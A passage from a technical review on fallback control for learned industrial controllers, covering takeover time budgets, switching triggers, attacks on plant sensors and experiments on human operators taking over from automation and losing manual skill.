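t_detect + t_decide + t_takeover < V/q

where V is the spare volume and q is the surplus inflow. Say the alarm comes after 15 minutes, operators take 10 minutes to decide, and starting the level loop takes another 15. By then 3.3 m³ of the 4 m³ has gone. If customers also use less water than usual and the surplus is 7 m³/h, the budget falls to 34 minutes and the tank overflows before the loop starts. In the emptier tank, the same 40 minutes would use up only about a tenth of the spare volume.

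Electrical systems can leave far less time. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) simulated a small local grid in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning controlled the voltage of a solar installation. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional proportional controller common in power systems. To find out how late their rule would switch, they replaced the neural network with a dummy controller that pushed the voltage towards a limit 3% above normal. Over 100 runs, the rule switched to the fallback after an average of 127.4 steps. Without the switch, the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2.

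Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the margin was about 9 milliseconds. Only an automatic switch can act in that time, and even a moderately slow network would use up much of it. The neural network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip to it took 4.34 milliseconds, but the switching rule avoided that delay because it ran inside the simulator.

### How optimisation weakens a fallback

Optimisers often save money by using spare capacity. A fuller tank needs less pumping at peak prices, and a more heavily loaded cable carries more power. The tank in the example stays within its limits and its electricity bill is lower, but its time budget has shrunk by nine-tenths, which nobody notices until the controller fails. If engineers approved the fallback when the tank usually had 40 m³ to spare, they need to check it again.

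One remedy is to require the optimiser to leave enough room for the fallback to work. For a 40-minute takeover and a surplus of up to 7 m³/h, it would always have to keep about 5 m³ of the tank free. Damare and colleagues built a similar limit into training. Their neural network lost 1,000 points whenever it chose an action that would trigger the fallback, and gained 100 when the voltage was close to its target. In 100 test runs on each of three versions of the grid, the trained controller never triggered the fallback.

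The fallback's own settings can also go out of date. Setting a loop's gain to half the value at which it oscillates gives a safety factor of two, but only at the operating point where technicians tuned it. Suppose they tuned a steam valve's loop with the valve about 60% open, and the learned controller has since found that the plant runs more cheaply with it 15% open. In some valves, each point of travel changes the steam flow twice as much at 15% as at 60%. The loop's corrections then have twice the intended effect, which uses up the safety factor, and the loop begins to oscillate after it takes over. If each point of travel had half the effect instead, the loop would be stable but slow, which matters when the time budget is short.

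Equipment also changes as heat exchangers foul and valves wear. When a loop is in daily use, operators notice it responding slowly or oscillating and ask for it to be retuned. They can't see these signs in an idle loop, so a fallback that worked when the learned controller was first used may have stopped working years before anyone needs it.

### Handing uncertain states to a solver

A monitor can check whether the plant is in the recoverable set only if engineers have a model that predicts the plant well. Without one, they can instead withdraw the learned controller when conditions are out of distribution. This trigger needs little more than the data the controller already uses. But unfamiliar conditions are not always dangerous, and the trigger does not check whether the fallback can still recover the plant.

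Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tried this on simulated electricity distribution networks. Every hour, the learned controller sets generators, batteries, capacitors and transformers. Several neural networks called critics estimate its future score, and each gives a whole distribution of possible scores. The spread within one distribution reflects ordinary randomness, such as passing clouds. Disagreement between the critics suggests that training did not cover the situation, and Zhang uses it as the trigger:

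U = (1/B) · Σ W(P_b, P*)²

P_b is one of B predicted distributions, P* is their average, and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If the distributions have the same shape, U is the variance of their means. For example, if five critics predict mean scores of −16, −17, −17, −17 and −18, U is 0.4. In a heatwave unlike anything in training, they might predict −5, −12, −17, −22 and −29. The average is still −17, but U is 67.6.

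When U reaches a threshold, control passes to an optimal power flow solver. The solver uses a model of the network to find the cheapest settings for the present hour that keep voltage and current within limits.

Zhang bases the threshold on harm. For states kept out of training, Zhang compares the learned controller with a reference policy and records how much more it breaks the limits and how much lower it scores. States where it does much worse form a critical set. Zhang then sets the threshold so that a chosen fraction ε of the critical states have a U below it. With 200 critical states and ε = 0.10, the learned controller would stay in control in about 20 of them. Each trained model needs its own threshold because the scale of U differs between models.

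The main test used a European low-voltage feeder with 907 connection points, and the controller set 286 values. With ε = 0.10, the solver took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess penalty for broken limits in critical states. With ε = 0.20, it took over in 61.5% and removed 88.0%. Raising ε therefore cut takeovers by about a fifth but doubled the remaining excess penalty, from 6% to 12%. Zhang does not separate ordinary days from unfamiliar ones in these figures, so they don't show how often the solver would take over in normal operation.

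The critics were hardly better than standard statistical methods at detecting unfamiliar conditions. When Zhang set each detector to catch 95% of unfamiliar episodes, the largest group of critics wrongly flagged 5.8% of normal ones, and the best standard method flagged 5.9%. The critics were much better at ranking episodes by harm. Their disagreement correlated with the loss in score at 0.61, while the correlations for the standard methods were slightly negative. This ranking is the stronger reason to use critics, because unfamiliar conditions that do no harm need no fallback.

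The solver plans only one hour at a time. If the learned controller has emptied the batteries before the evening peak, the solver has to start with them empty. The trigger does not check whether the solver can still keep the network within its limits from that state.

### Measuring the distance from familiar data

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) simulates a particle accelerator in which 22 magnets keep a beam narrow and smooth. The learned controller sets the magnets' strengths. The fallback is *extremum seeking*, which continually makes small changes to the settings, measures how a score responds, and moves towards settings that improve the score. It needs no model and can follow a machine that changes over time, but with 22 magnets it can be slow and may settle on a mediocre solution.

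The detector is a neural network that compresses each beam profile, which consists of 16,000 numbers, into just three. Saxena and Scheinker trained it on 680,000 simulated profiles so that ordinary ones would form a compact, bell-shaped cloud around zero. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new point from the centre of the cloud takes account of how widely the cloud spreads in each direction:

d² = (z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

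Here z holds the three numbers, m is the centre of the cloud, and S is its covariance matrix, which describes its width and tilt. When d² exceeds a threshold, extremum seeking takes over, starting from the settings the learned controller recommends.

To test the detector, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet by up to a metre, which had never happened in training. The beam became ragged, and the distance rose from roughly 2–4 for ordinary profiles to about 5–6 at the largest displacements. The detector had no information about the magnet's position, so it picked up the change from the beam profile alone. They mainly compared it with a version that compressed profiles into two numbers and reproduced them less accurately. The result is promising evidence for the signal but provides little evidence about the fallback, because they left tests of the complete switching system to future work. They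 also gave no threshold value or false-alarm rate.

Even the switching signal is hard to judge, because the switching rule uses the squared distance while the plot's label refers to the distance. If ordinary profiles are normally distributed, a threshold of 5 would send about 1 in 65,000 of them to the fallback when applied to the distance, but about 1 in 6 when applied to the squared distance.

### A guarantee of reaching the goal eventually

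*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) starts with a fallback that provably brings the system to a goal region and keeps it there. It adds a program, the wrapper, that is meant to give a learned controller some of the control without losing that property. The wrapper stores a record value from the learned controller's critic. The learned controller acts when the critic's current value improves on the record by at least a fixed amount ν, and that value then becomes the new record. Otherwise the fallback acts, apart from random exceptions that become rarer over time. Inside the goal region, the fallback normally stays in control.

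The proof bounds the number of times the learned controller can act. The critic's value is bounded above, so it can exceed its previous best by ν only a finite number of times. The probabilities of the random exceptions have a finite sum, so these exceptions also stop eventually. After that, only the fallback acts, and it reaches the goal as it would have alone.

This argument holds only if the critic has an upper bound, which engineers can impose by capping its output, and if exceptions die out fast enough. The fallback must also reach the goal from every state in which the learned controller might leave the system. A level loop could meet that condition even if the tank overflowed first, because the level would eventually return to its target. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper neither detects nor prevents limit violations.

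The basic guarantee also sets no time limit for reaching the goal. In the pendulum test, the critic's value had a ceiling of 0, and each new record had to beat the last by at least ν = 0.0155. Starting from a value of −100, the learned controller could in principle set about 6,450 new records, but each test lasted only 200 steps. A second theorem gives probabilities of reaching the goal by a certain time, but it requires further assumptions, including a known rate at which the fallback approaches the goal.

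The wrapper was tested on four simulated tasks, including the pendulum and an underwater vehicle, with 100 trials for each setting. It was compared with the learned controller alone, the fallback alone, and controllers trained with a penalty for missing the goal. The table shows the pendulum results with the best-trained learned controller. Scores closer to zero are better, and "Guarded" is a cautious setting of the wrapper.

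| Controller | Trials that reached the goal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 77% | −341 |
| Fallback alone | 100% | −373 |
| Controller trained with a penalty | 100% | −274 |
| Wrapper, Guarded setting | 100% | −203 |

The fallback supplied 84.7% of the actions in the Guarded trials, so a small contribution from the learned controller greatly improved the score. When the learned controller was poorly trained, every Guarded trial still reached the goal, but performance along the way could be poor. The underwater vehicle scored −1,889, against −660 with the fallback alone. Looser settings also reached the goal less reliably. In the pendulum task with a poorly trained controller, one of them reached it in only 12% of trials.

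### False alarms and missed ones

A threshold has to balance unnecessary switches against missed ones. Let p be the probability that the learned controller is about to cause harm, F the cost of an unnecessary switch, and M the cost of a missed one. Switching is cheaper on average when

p > F/(F + M)

If an unnecessary switch adds €40 to the waterworks' electricity bill and an overflow costs €20,000, switching is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.2%. The tank should therefore have a sensitive trigger, even though most of its alarms will be false. For example, if 10 days in 1,000 are abnormal, a detector with Zhang's rates, which catches 95% of abnormal days and flags 5.8% of normal ones, produces about 67 alarms, of which 57 are false.

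The trade-off changes if switching is itself risky. A badly tuned loop may oscillate, and operators who see six false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms. In that case, improving the fallback helps more than adjusting the threshold, because it makes every false alarm less harmful.

A high threshold also takes longer to cross. *OT-DETECT* (2026) describes a detector that adds up evidence of an attack until the total reaches a threshold h. It guarantees detection within d readings, with a probability of at most δ of missing the attack, if

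d ≥ (θh + ln(1/δ))/c

Here c measures how clearly the attack shows in each reading, and θ is a constant in the calculation. Suppose θ = 1, h = 5 and δ = 5%. The guarantee then holds after 16 readings for an obvious attack with c = 0.5, but only after 160 for a subtle one with c = 0.05. At one reading a minute, 160 readings take 2 hours 40 minutes, which is acceptable for the tank with an 8-hour budget but too long for the one with 48 minutes.

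Operators can also limit the damage from attacks that no detector catches by restarting the controller from a clean state at fixed intervals, even if there has been no alarm, as in *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024). For the nearly full tank, the interval would have to be well under 48 minutes.

### Chattering at the threshold

Suppose a monitor disables the learned controller whenever the tank has less than 6 m³ of spare capacity and restores it as soon as there is more. The learned controller fills the tank to that level, the level loop lowers it slightly, and the learned controller fills it again. Ripples on the water alone could trigger a switch every few seconds. Engineers call this *chattering*, and it wears out equipment. A separate threshold for the return, like the hotel controller's, prevents it. If the learned controller returns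 only when there is 11 m³ of spare capacity, and the volume of water changes by no more than 5 m³ an hour, each switch comes at least an hour after the last. A minimum dwell time has a similar effect.

Phan and colleagues propose two rules for switching back to the learned controller. One simulates the learned controller for a set number of steps and restores it only if it would not trigger the fallback again in that time. The other restores it once the plant is a set distance inside the switching boundary. Neither the rule in Zhang's study nor Saxena and Scheinker's proposed rule includes a second threshold or a minimum stay, so both could chatter.

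Another difficulty with out-of-distribution triggers is that the fallback changes the conditions they measure. It may bring the plant back to familiar conditions, after which the learned controller returns and repeats its mistake. Or it may run the plant in a way that never occurred in training, so the trigger never clears and the learned controller stays out of service.

### Attackers who keep the readings normal

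An intruder who knows about the detector will try not to trigger it. The table shows how each design could miss such an attack and which measurements its fallback uses.

| Study | Trigger | How an attack could go undetected | Fallback's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damare and colleagues | Plant is about to leave the recoverable set | False readings also reach the switching rule | Same currents as the neural network |
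| Zhang | Critics disagree | Critics agree about the false readings | Same network state as the learned controller |
| Saxena and Scheinker | Beam profile is unlike the training data | Attacker replays an ordinary profile | A score based on the same beam profile |
| Malaniya and colleagues | Critic's value sets no new record | Readings falsely suggest steady improvement | Same system state as the learned controller |

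Zhang simulated attackers who made limited changes to the readings. Disagreement between the critics generally rose, especially when the attackers had access to the model. But these attackers tried only to worsen the learned controller's estimated results. Zhang did not test attackers who also use access to the model to keep the disagreement low. A simpler attack would be to record the readings on an ordinary day and play them back while a cable overheats.

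A trigger based on the recoverable set is harder to evade, because it checks what the next command would do to the plant. Damare and colleagues searched for small changes to the neural network's inputs that would make it choose a dangerous action. They succeeded in at most 0.008% of attempts, and the switching rule handed control to the fallback in time. *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees* (2022) applies the same idea to attacks on actuators, using a detector based on how close the system is to becoming unsafe. The paper proves that this detector misses no such attack.

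Switching and recovery both depend on accurate measurements. If an intruder freezes the tank's level reading at its target value, the trigger does not activate. Even if a cautious operator switches to the level loop, the loop calculates an error of zero and leaves the pump running too fast. A mechanical float switch near the rim, wired directly to the pump, would still stop the pump. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues more generally for such variety because copies of the same equipment can share a fault, while different algorithms or types of sensor are less likely to fail together.

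After an alarm, operators still have to find out which data they can trust. The survey *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) warns that the time of the alarm does not reliably show when an attack began, because detectors take time to confirm an attack. Settings saved a few minutes before the alarm may therefore already be corrupt.

### What simulated plants leave out

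A simulated fallback often relies on unrealistically accurate information about the plant. Zhang's solver uses the same network and device limits as the simulation, but a real utility's records may contain errors. Simulated valves stick and simulated pumps fail to start only if a researcher programs them to. Damare and colleagues checked the model behind their switching rule against an industry-standard simulator and found average voltage differences of 0.04% to 0.12%. The close match makes a programming error less likely, but the comparison was between two simulations.

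Malaniya and colleagues left physical tests to future work, but Jäger and colleagues tested a real robot. In a simulation that used the same equations as their calculation of the recoverable set, looking one control step ahead was enough to keep the robot safe. They then used a more realistic simulator to estimate how far ahead the program had to look when the equations were no longer exact, and experiments on the robot showed that this estimate was close. Their program also kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. Process engineers could follow the same sequence, although few would let a full-size tank come close to overflowing for the final test.

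The fallbacks also differ from the ones most plants have. Zhang's solver and the wrapper are programs that need a working computer. If they share a server with the learned controller, one failure can disable both the controller and its fallback. The droop controller in the microgrid is closer to conventional control. The simulations by Zhang, by Saxena and Scheinker, and by Malaniya and colleagues include no operator, and their switching rules act within a single time step. In the tank example, people took 25 of the 40 minutes to decide what to do and start the level loop.

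## Experiments on operators who take over from automation

In the example of the nearly full tank, operators took 10 minutes to decide what to do after the alarm. That is plausible for someone who has run the pump by hand all evening and already knows that customers are using little water, but someone who has been watching a learned controller has to work this out first. Researchers have studied such takeovers for decades, but mostly with autopilots, decision aids and automated procedures. None of the experiments below had people take over from a learned controller that had been running the plant.

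### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on process plants and aircraft. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are rare and difficult. The computer does the easy ones, so operators get no practice from them. When operators do have to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

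Manual skill fades over months without use, but operators can lose their current knowledge of the plant within a shift. Bainbridge calls this knowledge *working storage*. It consists mostly of conclusions drawn from readings, such as how the plant will respond to the next change and what the operator will need to do in an hour. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. This was a habit, not a measured minimum, but it is long compared with many time budgets. If the operators of the nearly full tank needed 15 to 30 minutes instead of 10, their whole response would take 45 to 60 minutes, and the tank overflows after 48.

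Operators could avoid this delay by following the plant closely while the automation runs it, but people are bad at that. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster than they do and uses more variables. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A learned controller is even harder to check, because it has no written rules that an operator could learn and compare with its behaviour.

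Good control can also hide a developing fault. Suppose scale builds up inside the steam-heated vessel, and the controller has to open the valve 3 percentage points further each day to hold the temperature. Starting from 62%, the valve is fully open after about 13 days. The temperature holds steady until then, but afterwards it falls and no controller can stop it. An operator who moved the valve by hand would probably have noticed the trend in the first week.

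### Losing track of the plant

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations from stored rules, and then had to continue after it failed. Endsley and Kiris measured *situation awareness*, which means knowing the present state of a system, understanding what it implies and anticipating what will happen next. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Participants who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

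Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people take in less when they watch a decision being made than when they make it themselves. If so, giving operators more data will not be enough unless they also have a reason to use it.

A second problem is that operators can come to trust the automation too much. A person who has seen an automatic aid give the right answer fifty times has good reason to stop checking it. Psychologists call insufficient checking *complacency*, and the tendency to follow an aid's advice against other evidence *automation bias*. In either case, operators who accept a controller's bad decision will be late in switching it off.

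### Manual control after two hours with an aid

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports an experiment on both problems. Fifty-six engineering students trained for half a day to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Automatic controllers kept oxygen, pressure and other variables within limits, but valves leaked or stuck and sensors failed. The students had to identify each fault and order the right repair, which took 60 seconds. In the meantime they controlled the affected part by hand.

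The next day they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six matched faults in each. One group of 14 worked manually throughout. The other three groups worked manually in the first and last blocks and with an aid in the middle three. The least automated aid gave only a diagnosis. The second also listed the necessary actions, and the third carried them out once the student confirmed the plan.

| Aid | Average time to identify a fault | Oxygen out of range during faults | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Holding oxygen in range by hand afterwards |
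|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 | Better than in the first block |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 | Better than in the first block |
| Diagnosis, list and execution | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 | Slightly worse than in the first block |

The most automated aid gave the best results while it worked. When it was no longer available, its users could still diagnose faults as accurately as before, and the aided groups as a whole diagnosed them faster. But the users of the most automated aid had become slightly worse at managing the oxygen supply, while the other two groups had improved considerably. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this disadvantage weak.

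Another possible explanation is that students with the third aid missed practice rather than lost ability. Students with the first two aids carried out every repair and control action themselves for two hours, so they kept learning, while those with the third mostly confirmed plans. The practical result for a plant is similar, but missed practice is easier to remedy because operators can practise without giving up the automation.

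A larger effect appeared before the aid was withdrawn. In the fourth block, the aid misdiagnosed one additional fault, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly. Manzey and colleagues had told the students that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, but they had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error. A rule that operators must check certain readings before accepting a controller's decision would not have helped these 11.

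Manzey and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment, on a version of the same simulator, that suggests the opposite. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them in time. After the aid failed completely, users of the more automated version did better at manual control. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, apparently to maintain their own understanding of the system. But the veto put only them under time pressure, and practice effects were strong, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

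### The "lumberjack" effect

These conflicting results made it worth pooling experiments. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014, covering 18 experiments. DOA stands for *degree of automation*, which rises as automation moves from collecting information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lumberjack effect is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails, just as taller trees fall harder.

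The experiments used very different tasks, so the meta-analysis compared only rankings. For each experiment it calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step. The average was +0.51 across 16 experiments for routine performance, −0.34 across nine for manual performance after a breakdown, and −0.29 across 11 for situation awareness. Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns showed a decline in manual performance with more automation, and the other four showed practically none.

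The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared automation which only analyses information with automation which also chooses actions, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This result would matter for learned controllers, because nearly all of them choose actions. But only two of the six seem to have measured a return to manual control. They are the life-support experiment and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (2011), from the same group in Berlin.

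Rankings also don't measure the size of an effect. Manzey and colleagues called the effect weak, but it enters the meta-analysis as −0.82 because the ordering of the groups was clear even though the differences were small. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for any claim that takeovers go badly.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) is one of the experiments in which more automation did not make operators worse at taking over. Thirty participants did a dynamic control task at several levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. Performance after the failures was almost unrelated to the degree of automation (+0.03), and situation awareness was higher with more automation (+0.60).

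Automation can also leave people more attention for the problem. Bainbridge describes a study in which manual control was better when the operator had a single loop to manage, but an autopilot was better in a complex simulated cockpit. In another study, pilots planned further ahead during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, presumably because it freed them to think. Likewise, when a learned controller fails on one unit, the operator may do better if conventional loops keep running the others.

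### Crews in nuclear control rooms

Most participants in the meta-analysis were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the meta-analysis's predictions on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. The crews followed procedures for testing a pressure relief system, either manually or with a computer that automated the procedures to one of three degrees. Their awareness rose with more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

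Wickens and colleagues object that this failure did not test the lumberjack effect, because a valve in the plant failed to close while the computer with the procedures kept working. A test would have needed the computer itself to stop or give wrong instructions. They also argue that the awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what those readings were. And the operators' own ratings showed more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.

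Each condition also had only eight crews. If eight crews each work under two conditions, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate adverse effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had already answered some of this in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. They argued that the awareness measure had responded to changes of scenario, and that similar methods had revealed the expected effects in other experiments at the same laboratory in Halden, Norway. They also pointed to an experiment with air traffic controllers, included in the meta-analysis, in which more automation had no effect on performance after a failure.

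Their slides describe another experiment, from 2009, with a setup closer to a plant run by a learned controller. Automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators helped when something failed. The operators had no experience of automation that actively controlled the whole plant. The researchers searched performance data, recordings and interviews for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable events, against 127 cases in which operators had kept up, and had experts examine the 17. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

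This suggests that trained crews can follow what a highly automated plant is doing and deal with broken equipment while the automation keeps helping them. In a fallback from a learned controller, the crew loses that help, a case the nuclear experiments largely did not test.

### AI advice during a takeover

Two recent experiments used a simulated formaldehyde plant to study people who switch from automatic to manual control. The first, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), divided 47 participants into two groups. Both groups had on-screen procedures, and one also had an AI system that suggested actions. The participants faced three faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and they had to set the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand.

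The AI system had two parts. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault, sometimes before the first alarm, and selected the relevant step of the procedure. If the step required a valve setting, a program trained by reinforcement learning proposed an exact number. The system showed this number only if it fell within the range recommended by the probabilistic model. Otherwise, it showed only the range. Participants with the AI system reported lower workload and better awareness. Among them, larger departures from the suggested settings were associated with worse outcomes.

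In this experiment the conventional loop fails and the learned program remains to help, which reverses the usual order of a fallback. The suggestions were always sound, so the experiment could not show whether people would follow a bad one, as 18 students did in Berlin. It also did not require anyone to continue after the system stopped. Operators who isolate a plant during a cyberattack may lose a learned controller and a cloud-based adviser at once, and will need procedures that work without either.

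Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared simpler forms of support in the same plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and divided them into four groups. The first group had the ordinary alarm system and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms. The third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these and an AI adviser.

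Filtering alarms made little difference when there were few of them. It helped in the hardest scenario, where cooling failed, alarms flooded the screen, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field operator could make the repair. The group with filtered alarms made fewer errors (p = 0.034) and kept the temperature under control for longer (p = 0.002). On-screen procedures helped participants set the nitrogen valve faster in the easiest scenario but did not reduce errors in the hardest. Neither kind of support made participants switch to manual control sooner.

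Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the first two groups, so one or two would probably reach p < 0.05 by chance. The result for the duration of control is therefore more convincing than the one for errors. The faults began 60 seconds into each run, so the experiment is a good test of a sudden switch to manual control but a poor test of the effects of hours spent watching.

### Warnings, displays and manual periods

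Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms for anything rare that operators must notice quickly, including the failure of other alarms. When good control hides a fault, the alarm has to monitor the controller's output as well as the variable it controls. In the example of the vessel with scale buildup, a temperature alarm sounds after 13 days, when the valve has reached its limit. An alarm set at a valve position of 75% sounds after a little over four days, which leaves more than a week to clean the vessel. Bainbridge also wants automation to fail obviously, since a gradual decline is harder to notice.

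A warning before the handover should help too, because people need time to change from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves. Abbas and colleagues' system gave early warnings, but they tested it only as a whole, so we don't know how much the warnings contributed. When operators plan to isolate a plant that is still running well, they can spend half an hour reviewing its trends and then take over one unit at a time, if the attack allows it.

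There is little evidence that better displays help operators take over, though the idea is plausible. The meta-analysis found no sign that clear displays of the automation's state reduce the harm from a breakdown, but it had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. Bainbridge suggests showing the target value next to the actual one, which costs little. A display for a learned controller could also show the valve position that the conventional loop would choose, so that operators see how far it differs from the current one. But a display designed for normal operation can hide the start of abnormal operation, and operators who rely on computer screens may lose them in an emergency. Bainbridge therefore supports hard-wired instruments for the most important readings.

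Keeping people involved in decisions has more direct support. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), 12 professional pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer also made that decision. Both forms of automation reduced tracking errors compared with manual control, so the pilots lost little by staying involved. A learned controller could similarly propose setpoints for an operator to approve. This works for a few decisions an hour, but nobody can meaningfully approve a new valve position every second. Approval can also easily become a habit, as it did for the Berlin students.

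Periods of manual control are the most direct remedy, and Bainbridge suggests a short one in each shift. They give operators practice and force them to find out what the plant is doing. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Switching to manual may have kept those operators ready to take over. Where manual operation is too risky or expensive, a simulator can replace it. A very simple simulator is enough to teach how the process behaves, but training fast reactions requires an accurate one.

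Training can also include failures of the automation. Manzey and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same simulator in which people whose aid had failed during training were less likely to accept a diagnosis without checking it. In their own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a long run of correct advice. These results suggest letting operators see a learned controller make convincing mistakes in a simulator before they rely on it in the plant.

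None of these remedies helps when the operator has too little time. Bainbridge's rule is that manual takeover is suitable only if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

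### From students to plant operators

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses data from licensed operators, former operators and novices because each source has strengths and weaknesses. Novices such as students are plentiful, so researchers can run the same fault with dozens of them. Licensed operators know their plant, work in crews and practise emergencies in simulators. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex plants differ in kind from simple laboratory tasks, so results from one cannot predict performance in the other. Wickens and colleagues consider it an open question whether they can.

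For these reasons, student experiments probably exaggerate the difficulty of a takeover, but other features make it look too easy. The Berlin students had learned manual control the day before and used an aid for two hours, while operators may rely on a learned controller for months. Participants also expect something to go wrong, and they don't have to take calls about deliveries or look after three other units at the same time. Their displays show accurate readings, which operators cannot assume during a cyberattack.

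Optimisation can change how a plant normally runs, and these experiments did not test how operators cope with that. In the Berlin simulator, the aid handled faults but left normal operation alone, so the students returned to the system they had practised on. After months of optimisation, even an operator with twenty years' experience may take over a plant that behaves differently from the one they remember, and their first corrections may be too large or too late. Engineers could test for this by loading the plant's current operating conditions into a training simulator, withdrawing the learned controller without notice, and measuring how long a normal shift crew takes to regain control.

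## Studies of how manual skill fades and how practice restores it

A crew tested on how well it can take over may do worse a year later, because manual skill fades without practice. Psychologists study this loss by training people, keeping them away from the task for a time, and then testing them again.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results on skill loss from 53 articles. Immediately after training, people had lost almost no skill. After more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person after that gap does worse than about 92% of people who have just finished training.

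The figure for long gaps is rough. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of 457 reports, criticises earlier reviews for relying on few studies, most with short gaps. Research on industrial plants has the same weakness. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) covers 58 studies of complex tasks, and the average gap in the experiments was about 17 weeks, while a learned controller could easily run for years between serious failures.

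### Why some abilities last longer

Arthur and colleagues found that disuse impaired performance less on physical tasks than on cognitive ones. Taking over a plant by hand involves both kinds of task, and it also requires some knowledge that can go out of date even if the operator remembers it perfectly.

Motor skill lasts longest. Someone steering a vehicle sees the effect of each movement and corrects it, so the task prompts the next action. Unfortunately, running an industrial plant takes little motor skill. A control-room operator types in a valve position, and the hard part is choosing the number.

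Memory for procedures fades faster because nothing in the plant prompts the next step. An operator who has just drained the steam-heated vessel's supply line can't tell from the line which valve to open next. A written procedure can replace this memory if it is up to date and the operator can find it.

*Diagnosis* means working out from several readings what has gone wrong. Serious faults are rare and differ from one another, so operators get little practice at diagnosing them, even in a plant they run by hand.

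*Knowledge of the particular plant* includes how far to open the steam valve on a cold day and which gauge sticks. This knowledge can go out of date. An operator may correctly remember that the vessel needed the valve 62% open, but scale has since raised the figure to 75%. Operators may also not remember rare events well enough to prepare for them. The 2022 review describes a chemical plant whose staff prepared for Hurricane Harvey but underestimated it, because none of the experienced operators could remember how severe earlier flooding had been. The staff could not keep a flammable material cool, and it decomposed and caught fire.

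Much of what people seem to have forgotten is still in memory. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, start from a theory that skills remain stored but become harder to retrieve as newer routines compete with them, which would explain why relearning is often quick. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people who had learned to stitch under a microscope were slower a year later. On an immediate second attempt, they were about 6 minutes faster and roughly back to their trained speed. The quality of their stitching also improved but stayed below the trained level.

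### A start-up procedure after two weeks

Frank and Kluge tested several kinds of refresher on a simulated plant that separates waste water into purified water and gas. They trained 240 engineering students who had never done the task before, 80 in each of three experiments, and analysed the results of 226. Each student trained for two hours to start up the plant, first with a manual and then four times without help.

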